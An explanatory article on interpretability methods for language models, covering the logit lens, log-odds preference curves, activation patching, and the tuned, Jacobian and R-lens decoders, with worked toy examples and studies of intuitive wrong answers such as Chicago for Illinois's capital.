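# Measuring Where in a Network's Layers an Answer Is Promoted or Suppressed

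## How a network's prediction can be read at every layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adjusts a running internal state. Users see only the prediction decoded from the final state. But each state is a list of numbers, and anyone with the model's weights can record the earlier states and decode each one as if it were the final one. The resulting predictions show at which layers an answer becomes more or less probable.

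Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of Illinois is" with Springfield. Chicago, which is bigger and better known, may still have scored higher at a middle layer. We can check by decoding the model's state at each layer into scores for possible next words. This method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It takes little computation, since a single run of the model yields the state at every layer. The results need careful interpretation, because the later layers may not use a word that we can decode from an earlier state.

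### From text to scores

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. It then keeps one vector for each position in the text, and each layer in turn changes these vectors.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to mix information from those positions' vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads of one layer act independently and that their outputs add up. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention mostly moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve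 facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so the state after layer $\ell$ is a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the total output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

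After the last layer, the model first normalises the state. The older recipe, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a single score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

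$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same closing steps to a state from lower in the stack:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The formula gives the model's real output at the last layer. At any earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if it skipped all the later layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these intermediate scores pseudo-logits. Some presentations leave out the normalisation, but *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains that training fits the unembedding to normalised vectors, so a raw intermediate state would be the wrong kind of input.

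What the lens leaves out is easy to write down. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) expresses the real logits in terms of the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything that comes later, which in the notation used here is

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+m_k)\Big).$$

The lens drops the sum, which suits some purposes. The same paper uses the plain lens instead of a trained alternative because the aim is to measure how close a state already is to one from which the answer can be read, not what further processing would make of it.

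*Week 1*, the opening unit of Northeastern's course on interpretability, includes an example using the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Across the layers, the top decoded word changes from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn", and finally to "trumpet".

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with 250 billion parameters that also has 48 layers, but has a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn tokens into vectors, and the transpose of that matrix to turn the last vector into token scores. The vectors at both ends of the network can therefore be read as words, so nostalgebraist tried converting the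 vectors from the middle layers into token scores too.

Most of the intermediate predictions also made sense. The test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the lowest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a word of roughly the right type. Higher layers produced sensible candidates, which the last layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, but the final output was "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early candidate was "million" and the final output was a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". The lens therefore shows how the network approaches its own output, even when that output doesn't match the text. By the middle layers, the final top token usually ranked high even where it was not yet first.

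In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 was given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the decoded predictions until the very last layers. The network must have represented the word all along in a form that the lens could not show as a candidate for the next word. nostalgebraist had at first concluded that the network discards its input almost immediately. Two readers then suggested measuring the distance to the input directly, and it turned out that input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high out of 50,000. The post includes the caveat that the lens shows only some of the information in a state.

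Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that intermediate states will be readable. A network could compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return gibberish even though no information was lost. nostalgebraist points to two features of real transformers that make readable states more likely. First, each layer adds to its input, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, two steps of size 1 add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single step of size 2 adds 4. Together, these features encourage the state to move gradually towards the output in a fixed coordinate system.

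This account is plausible but unproven, and it depends on the architecture. Some recent designs replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques do not carry over to them directly. Early-layer readings need caution even in ordinary transformers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers mostly predict very frequent tokens, which later layers replace with rarer words that fit the context. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the plain lens also fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This failure led researchers to build corrected decoders.

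### Comparing two answers

A distribution over 50,000 tokens is unwieldy, and often only two of them matter: the correct answer $C$ and a particular wrong answer $I$. The usual measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compute it at every layer for pairs such as Springfield and Chicago. Writing out the softmax shows why it is convenient:

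$$\log p_C - \log p_I = \Big(z_C - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_I - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_C - z_I$$

The softmax denominator, which sums over every token in the vocabulary, cancels, so the log-odds equal the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A value of zero means the two answers are equally probable, a negative value means the wrong answer is more probable, and a value of 2 means the correct answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The preference curve in the following sections is a plot of the log-odds against the layers.

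A single logit means little on its own. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies each term $e^{z_j}$ in the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^c$, so no probability changes. If a layer raises Springfield's logit by 3 and every other logit by 3 as well, Springfield becomes no more likely. Such a shift doesn't change the differences between logits.

Plots of probabilities can also mislead, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability much more near 50 per cent than near 0 or 100. In a vocabulary of just two tokens, raising the correct answer's log-odds by 2 takes its probability from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent if the log-odds start at −6, but from 27 to 73 per cent if they start at −1. A layer can therefore look decisive merely because it acted when the probability was near 50 per cent. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation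 patching*, trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree.

They also note that the difference rises just as much when the wrong answer's score falls as when the correct answer's score rises, so it is worth looking at the two scores separately. A positive difference also doesn't mean that the correct answer ranks first. For example, Springfield can score well above Chicago at a layer where both rank far below "the".

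### What the state favours and what a layer adds

As a concrete example, suppose a toy network has three layers, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of two tokens, Springfield and Chicago. The unembedding leaves these numbers unchanged, so the first is Springfield's logit and the second is Chicago's. We ignore normalisation for now.

| Stage | Added to the stream | State afterwards | Log-odds of the addition alone | Log-odds of the state | Probability of Springfield |
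|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (1, 1) | – | 0 | 50% |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | −2 | −2 | 12% |
| Layer 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | +1 | −1 | 27% |
| Layer 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | (5, 3) | +3 | +2 | 88% |

After layer 2, the state still favours the wrong answer, Chicago, by 1, but the layer's own update favours the right answer, Springfield, by 1. The two readings differ because the state sums up everything so far, including what layer 1 did, while the update isolates one layer's contribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between the logit lens, which gives an aggregate view of the stream, and direct logit attribution, which scores a single layer or head.

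The table also shows two ways a layer can suppress an answer. Layer 3 lowers Chicago's logit. Layer 2 raises Chicago's logit by 0.5 but still suppresses it, because it raises Springfield's by 1.5 and only the differences between logits affect the output.

In the toy network, each state's log-odds equal the previous state's log-odds plus the layer's push. Normalisation breaks this relationship in real models. With RMSNorm applied and all gains set to one, the toy network's three states give log-odds of about −0.89, −0.33 and +0.49. The signs are unchanged because RMSNorm divides both numbers in a state by the same positive quantity, but the sizes of the steps change. Layer 3's push was three times that of layer 2, yet its step on the normalised curve is only about 1.4 times as large. In a stream with more dimensions, a layer can also move the preference curve without pushing either answer.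 If it adds a large vector unrelated to either city, the state vector grows longer, normalisation divides by more, and the log-odds shrink towards zero.

### Testing whether a state matters

Barez and colleagues stress that lens readings are correlational, since a decoded token shows at most that someone can recover that information from the state, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the state. In activation patching, they save an internal state from a run on one prompt, use it to overwrite the corresponding state in a run on a similar prompt, and see whether the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When a layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is inserted, the output becomes "Paris".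 The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that same state, so the top decoded word would not have led a reader to expect "Paris".

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of copying a state between runs. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore an answer, while copying a corrupted state into an intact run tests whether the original state is necessary for the answer. If the output depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover the answer because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer, so only the second test detects A's role.

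Ablation is cruder than patching. It overwrites a state or a component's output with zeros or with an average over many inputs, which removes everything that state or output carried, not only the difference between two prompts. Both methods can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate for the change. In one result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. To measure the effect, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference again, partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer.

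### Choices every study makes

The lens scores single tokens, but answers are often longer than one token. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models divide words differently. The common solution, used by Hu and colleagues, is to score only the first token of each answer. This works as long as the first token identifies the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. A high score for "photo" could then point to that word or to many others. If two answers begin with the same token, as New York and New Orleans do when "New" is its own token, the log-odds between them are zero at every layer, so this method can't distinguish them.

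Spelling variants cause a less obvious problem. In many vocabularies, "Paris" with a space in front and "Paris" without one are separate tokens, and lower-case "paris" may be another. An experimenter who tracks the wrong variant will measure a very low probability for the answer. Adding up the probabilities of all variants avoids this. The softmax denominator still cancels in the log-odds, but the result is no longer the difference of two logits, so it no longer splits neatly into one contribution per layer.

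A transformer computes a prediction at every position in the text, so a prompt of 20 tokens run through 48 layers gives 960 states to read. For a preference curve, the natural place to read is the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. A state at an earlier position, such as the one at "Tower", may hold facts that attention has not yet carried forward. Studies can also read more than once per layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) decodes the stream both before attention and before the MLP, which helps show which of the two promoted or suppressed an answer.

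Both the prompt and the model need to be chosen carefully. Hu and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, because that training can lead a model to put probability on tokens unrelated to the answer. Lincroft and colleagues saw a related difficulty in a workshop with philosophy students, where one participant wanted to watch a rhyme emerge through the layers. The first prompt produced a more common word that did not rhyme, and the intended contrast appeared only after the prompt was rewritten. They concluded that the lens works best when the text has a single predictable next token.

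## Three decoders: logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

A preference curve depends on the decoder as well as the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". Under the logit lens, the relevant tokens appeared only at layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looked like noise. Under the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's state, the same computation seemed to start six layers earlier, at layer 3, where one MLP unit already promoted "worst". At layer 5, another unit decoded to "opposite".

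The logit lens, the tuned lens and the newer Jacobian lens (J-lens) share one form:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens uses no correction, so $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. The tuned lens learns both. The J-lens takes $A_\ell$ from the network's own derivatives and has no $b_\ell$. To see what this choice does to a preference curve, let $w_C$ and $w_I$ be the rows of the unembedding for the correct and the wrong answer. With RMSNorm and all gains set to one, the log-odds are

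$$\frac{(w_C - w_I)\cdot(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)}{\mathrm{rms}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines which answer leads. Changing $A_\ell$ changes the direction along which we measure the state, and changing $b_\ell$ shifts the numerator by the same amount on every prompt. Either change can turn a lead for Chicago into a lead for Springfield, even though the network stays the same.

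### The logit lens's assumption and its bias

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed where this fails in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the 2023 paper that introduced the tuned lens. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. nostalgebraist had already tried to fix the method for GPT-Neo by running the last layer before decoding, with partial success.

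Even where the readings looked sensible, they were biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once under the lens and once under the model's real output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the real outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

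A bias this large can produce a dip in a preference curve by itself. If the lens underrates Springfield's token in the middle layers, Springfield will seem to fall behind there and recover later, regardless of the prompt. In Llama, for example, the raw lens overstates a reversal that occurs on negated sentences. Decoding the same two tokens on unrelated prompts would reveal the bias.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, the lens drops the later layers' updates, which need not average zero, and the network may depend on their average as a constant. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. The directions in which states vary most are less alike the farther apart two layers are, and a few coordinates with very large values can appear abruptly, as two do at layer 4 of Pythia 12B.

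### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has one correction for each problem. The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. For each layer, training looks for the pair that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

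where $p_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's real output and the average runs over many positions in ordinary text. The model's own weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks.

In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A correction trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers. Corrections trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, increasing the loss by at most 0.3 bits per byte. In a causal test, the researchers found the directions that most influenced the lens and erased them from the model's states. These directions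 also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output, which is evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses.

The training objective rewards a decoder for anticipating what the later layers will do, which can hide the answer an intermediate state favours. In the toy network, again ignoring normalisation, layer 2 leaves the state at (2.5, 3.5), one point in Chicago's favour, and layer 3 then adds (2.5, −0.5). Suppose layer 3 adds that same vector on every training prompt. The tuned lens can then learn it as $b_2$ and will decode the layer-2 state as (5, 3), two points in Springfield's favour. For the state after layer 1, which is (1, 3), it can learn the sum of both later updates, (4, 0), and decode (5, 3) again. The tuned curve is therefore flat at +2 and doesn't show the layers at which the state favoured Chicago.

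Real updates vary with the prompt, so no fixed correction can predict them this well. Still, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the trained matrix was effectively the identity. Without $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens, so its advantage there came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final answer. On a two-step question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars", it ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network.

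If a linear map can predict "red" from a state, the state carries information about the answer, but the network may not have computed the answer by that layer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly states that its logit-lens and tuned-lens curves measure how accessible a prediction is to a decoder, not which layers compute it.

### The Jacobian lens

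Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in July 2026. Instead of training a decoder to match the output, they measured how small changes to a state affect the end of the network. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of a final state per tiny change in number $j$ of the state at layer $\ell$. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

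$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t\le t'}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average is over the position $t$ of the changed state, the positions $t' \ge t$ where the effect is measured, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$, then applying the usual normalisation and unembedding, gives a score for every token. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects at the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens.

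In the toy network, layer 3 adds the same vector whatever its input, so a nudge to the layer-2 state reaches the output unchanged. The Jacobian is the identity, and the J-lens gives the same result as the logit lens, with Chicago ahead. Suppose instead that layer 3 gets its 2.5 for Springfield by copying the first number in the state, which is also 2.5. A nudge to that number then comes out doubled, and the J-lens decodes (2.5, 3.5) as (5, 3.5). The J-lens therefore includes what later layers typically do with the contents of a state, but not what they would add whatever the state.

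A derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to turn a state into a word with how that prompt uses the state. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over prompts, which removes much of what is specific to one context. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses on their tests, and more data brought modest gains.

#### Words for later

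Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly even if the model is not about to produce it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the top J-lens token over a range of layers was "orange". It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers. The copied sentence has nothing to do with oranges, but the model could have said "orange" later if the conversation had turned to its instructions.

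This makes the J-lens a poor guide to the model's current guess at the next word. Through most of the network, it matched the model's actual next-token distribution less closely than the tuned lens or even the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as desirable. In a preference curve drawn with the J-lens, a lead for Chicago therefore means that the state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say "Chicago" now or later. The model may only have Chicago available as a related fact.

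On the two-step question about Mars, the decoders gave three different histories of one computation. The layer numbers are percentages of the network's depth.

| Decoder | Correction | What it estimates | Top tokens on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | The output if the later layers did nothing | Fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and vector | The eventual next-token distribution | "red" from layer 38 |
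| J-lens | Average Jacobian | Words the state disposes the model to say now or later | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues extended the comparison to six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that was not in the prompt or the predicted output. They checked how highly each lens ranked that word at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's margin over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for misspellings, rhymes, arithmetic and prompts in other languages. These tests favour a decoder that displays intermediate words, so they don't show which lens gives the most accurate preference curve between two candidate answers.

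J-lens directions also had larger causal effects. On two-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed the output distribution roughly twice as much as erasing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Edits along J-lens directions also changed the final answer more often.

### Noisy early layers, next-word late layers

The J-lens works better at some depths than others. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly uninterpretable. Coherent concepts appeared from about layer 38 to about layer 92. After that, the readings became predictions of the next token, and all three lenses converged. A concept can therefore disappear from a J-lens reading near the output just because the next token has replaced it.

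The early noise may arise because the first layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or because they hold such content in a form that the J-lens decodes incorrectly. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. Let $y$ be the average of the final states at the present and later positions. The straight-line map that best predicts $y$ from the state $h$ has the slope

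$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly. Real networks introduce two errors, because their states are not Gaussian and a linear map cannot exactly reproduce a nonlinear function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output, so the lens should be least reliable in the early layers.

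Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, dispute the Gaussian step. States in real transformers have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. Their own account rests on an identity for how strongly the lens responds to a direction $v$ of unit length:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

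Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final states. The factor $\rho_\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ does the same across contexts. If a nudge raises a word's score by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average is zero and the lens misses the direction, even though it affects the word in every context. In four open-weight models, the leading J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

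The two accounts agree that a blank reading can come from the averaging. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a clear case in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. A J-lens aimed at the final state gave only punctuation throughout the first three loops. The loops did contain information, but the linear effect the lens measures had faded before it reached the final state. Aiming the lens at a nearer target fixed the problem.

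#### The R-lens

Blank and colleagues proposed the R-lens in 2026 to correct the readings from early layers. To compute a Jacobian, software works backwards from the output through every layer, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens changes the rules of this backward computation, for example by treating the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, without changing the model's forward run.

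In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens surfaced "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first did so at layer 14. In nearly all the models Blank and colleagues tested, erasing the R-lens directions for such intermediate concepts reduced accuracy more than erasing the J-lens directions did. This supports the view that early layers hold usable concepts that the J-lens misses, and is evidence against the possibility that a linear map merely supplied "Japan" because it is so closely associated with "sushi".

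The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models. *U-Space* (2026), which studies when and why language models become uncertain, also compared both lenses on its own task. The two lenses' results correlated strongly across layers, and the R-lens was no better in the early ones.

### Replications and reviews

An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This result alone is weak evidence against the J-lens, since Gurnee and colleagues had also found it to be the worst next-token predictor. A second test gave stronger evidence. It scored tokens one to five positions ahead, where the J-lens should do well, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance. In GPT-2 small the gap was about 8 to 9 nats, so the J-lens gave the right tokens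 several thousand times less probability.

The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but a refit on 150 changed almost nothing. The choice of model may matter more. nostalgebraist devised the logit lens for GPT-2 models, and it works unusually well on them. Another experiment on GPT-2 medium found that a few directions dominated the fitted Jacobian and gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which blends the J-lens with the logit lens, improved next-token readings at all layers, and at layer 12 the blend slightly beat the logit lens. These experiments show that simply replacing the logit lens with the J-lens doesn't always improve readings on small models. They don't contradict the results on Claude, since neither repeated the original test of whether the lens reveals a known intermediate word.

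Anthropic also published an invited commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two collaborators reproduced several of the paper's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a Jacobian lens fitted on only 25 prompts. Nanda judged the method more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, because he expected an average of Jacobians to miss some concepts and produce false positives. He also noted that variants restricted to the present position were only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests, and concluded that most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions.

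In Nanda's explanation of the contrast with trained decoders, regression finds whatever in the final state tends to accompany a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures how slightly strengthening the concept would change the model's output, so those associations have little effect on it. Yan and colleagues' result complicates this explanation, because the average derivative and the regression slope are the same matrix for Gaussian states. Part of the difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens must then come from the tuned lens having a constant term and targeting only the next token.

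### When a low score doesn't mean missing information

A plain lens can be badly misleading, as a classifier from particle physics shows. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to identify whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collider, came from a top quark or from lighter particles. The network's four particle-attention layers process the particles, and two class-attention blocks then combine them into a classification.

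Rai and Ganguly decoded every stage with both a logit lens and a probe. The logit lens applied the network's own final classifier to the average particle state. The probe was a separate linear classifier that they trained at each stage on 7,000 labelled jets and tested on 3,000 others. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet receives a higher score than a randomly chosen background jet, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

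| Stage | Logit lens | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

Through the lens, the network appears to move away from the correct answer in the fourth layer and then reach it in a single step at the first class block. The probe shows that the information was present throughout. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the jump reflects a rotation into the coordinates that the final classifier uses and adds no new information about the jet.

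An AUC of 0.111 is so far below chance that reversing the lens's scores would give 0.889. The lens found a strong signal, but the signal was reversed in the final classifier's coordinates, so most pairs of jets were put in the wrong order. A similar misalignment in a language model could make a middle layer appear to favor the wrong answer on a preference curve. The mismatch is probably less severe in a language model, which has one continuous residual stream, than in the jet network, whose final classifier learned only from the output of the class blocks.

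The probe has the opposite weakness. It scored 0.918 on the input embedding, before any attention layer had run, because training on labelled jets let it do part of the classification itself. A high probe score means a linear classifier can extract the answer, but the network may not have done so yet.

A vector can change a model's behaviour even when a lens cannot decode the answer from it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its state. The vectors steered the models, but both lenses showed almost no sign of the answer. A tuned lens might recover an answer stored in shifted coordinates, but in the best case, Mistral's base model, it raised the share of decoded tokens related to the correct output only from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent. The tuned lens in that experiment could rescale each coordinate but not mix them, so a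 full matrix might do better.

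## Capital cities: when an intuitive wrong answer leads in the middle layers

Researchers have used the logit lens to look for a pattern familiar from psychology, in which a quick wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. The work began with trick questions of a kind psychologists call cognitive reflection tests. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave a range of models a question in which something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, and asked when the space was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, since the last doubling takes the space from half full to full, but it is tempting to halve 60 and answer 30. A well-known theory attributes answers like 30 to fast, automatic thinking, or System 1, and answers like 59 to slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2.

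The smallest models in that study mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. As models grew, intuitive errors replaced these, and the largest GPT-3 model answered "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 usually avoided the intuitive error, but it wrote out some reasoning in 97 per cent of its responses. The paper concluded that models have no internal equivalent of System 2, so that an intuitive error can only come from a process like System 1.

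That conclusion treats one run through the layers as a single step. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, a 2024 workshop paper by Hu and Franke, examines what happens within that step. Hu and Franke gave models cognitive reflection tasks without letting them write out any reasoning, and added statements meant to encourage deeper or shallower thinking. The statements described personality traits or physical, metabolic or social circumstances. Hu and Franke report suggestive evidence that these statements shifted the models' preferences between correct and intuitive answers. They also used the logit lens and found that the intuitive answer led in early layers even when the model's final preference was for the correct one.

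Number puzzles don't suit this method well. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to answer that the ball costs $0.10, but the correct price is $0.05. If a tokenizer splits off the dollar sign, both answers begin with the same token and the preference curve is zero at every layer. A common number such as "30" might also lead a rarer one such as "59" in the early layers, whatever the puzzle. Capital cities usually avoid the shared first token, but they still have the frequency problem, because Chicago is a more common word than Springfield.

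### Items with and without a competitor

Hu and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to 18 language models, two vision models and six kinds of task. The language models come from six families (GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Falcon-3), at three sizes each. The smallest has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, and the largest has 405 billion in 126. For four of the six tasks, the table gives an example with a competing intuitive answer.

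| Task | Example | Correct / intuitive answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield / Chicago | 56 people typed answers |
| Capitals, recognition | The same question after a sentence naming both cities | Springfield / Chicago | 41 people pressed one of two keys |
| Animal categories | "A whale is a type of" | mammal / fish | 108 people moved a mouse to a category |
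| Gender bias | "The nurse is somebody's grandfather. The nurse is a" | man / woman | None |
| Syllogisms | Two premises and a conclusion to judge | valid / invalid, or the reverse | Published accuracy and response times |
| Object recognition | A distorted photograph | One of 16 categories, no set competitor | Published accuracy and response times |

In the capitals task, 42 items (11 countries and 31 US states) have a competitor because the capital is not the largest city. Another 20 have no competitor because the capital is the city that comes to mind first. The other text tasks have the same contrast. Only 6 of the 19 animals are untypical of their category, such as whales, which are mammals but resemble fish. The rest are typical, such as salmon. In the syllogisms, the competitor comes from prior belief, as when an argument is invalid but its conclusion is plausible. Half of the 192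 syllogisms use invented words such as "pand" and "phrite", about which nobody has prior beliefs.

A biased lens can produce a dip on any question, so a dip on "The capital of Illinois is" would mean little on its own. If the dip reflects competition from an intuitive wrong answer, it should be deeper or last longer on questions that have such an answer than on questions that don't.

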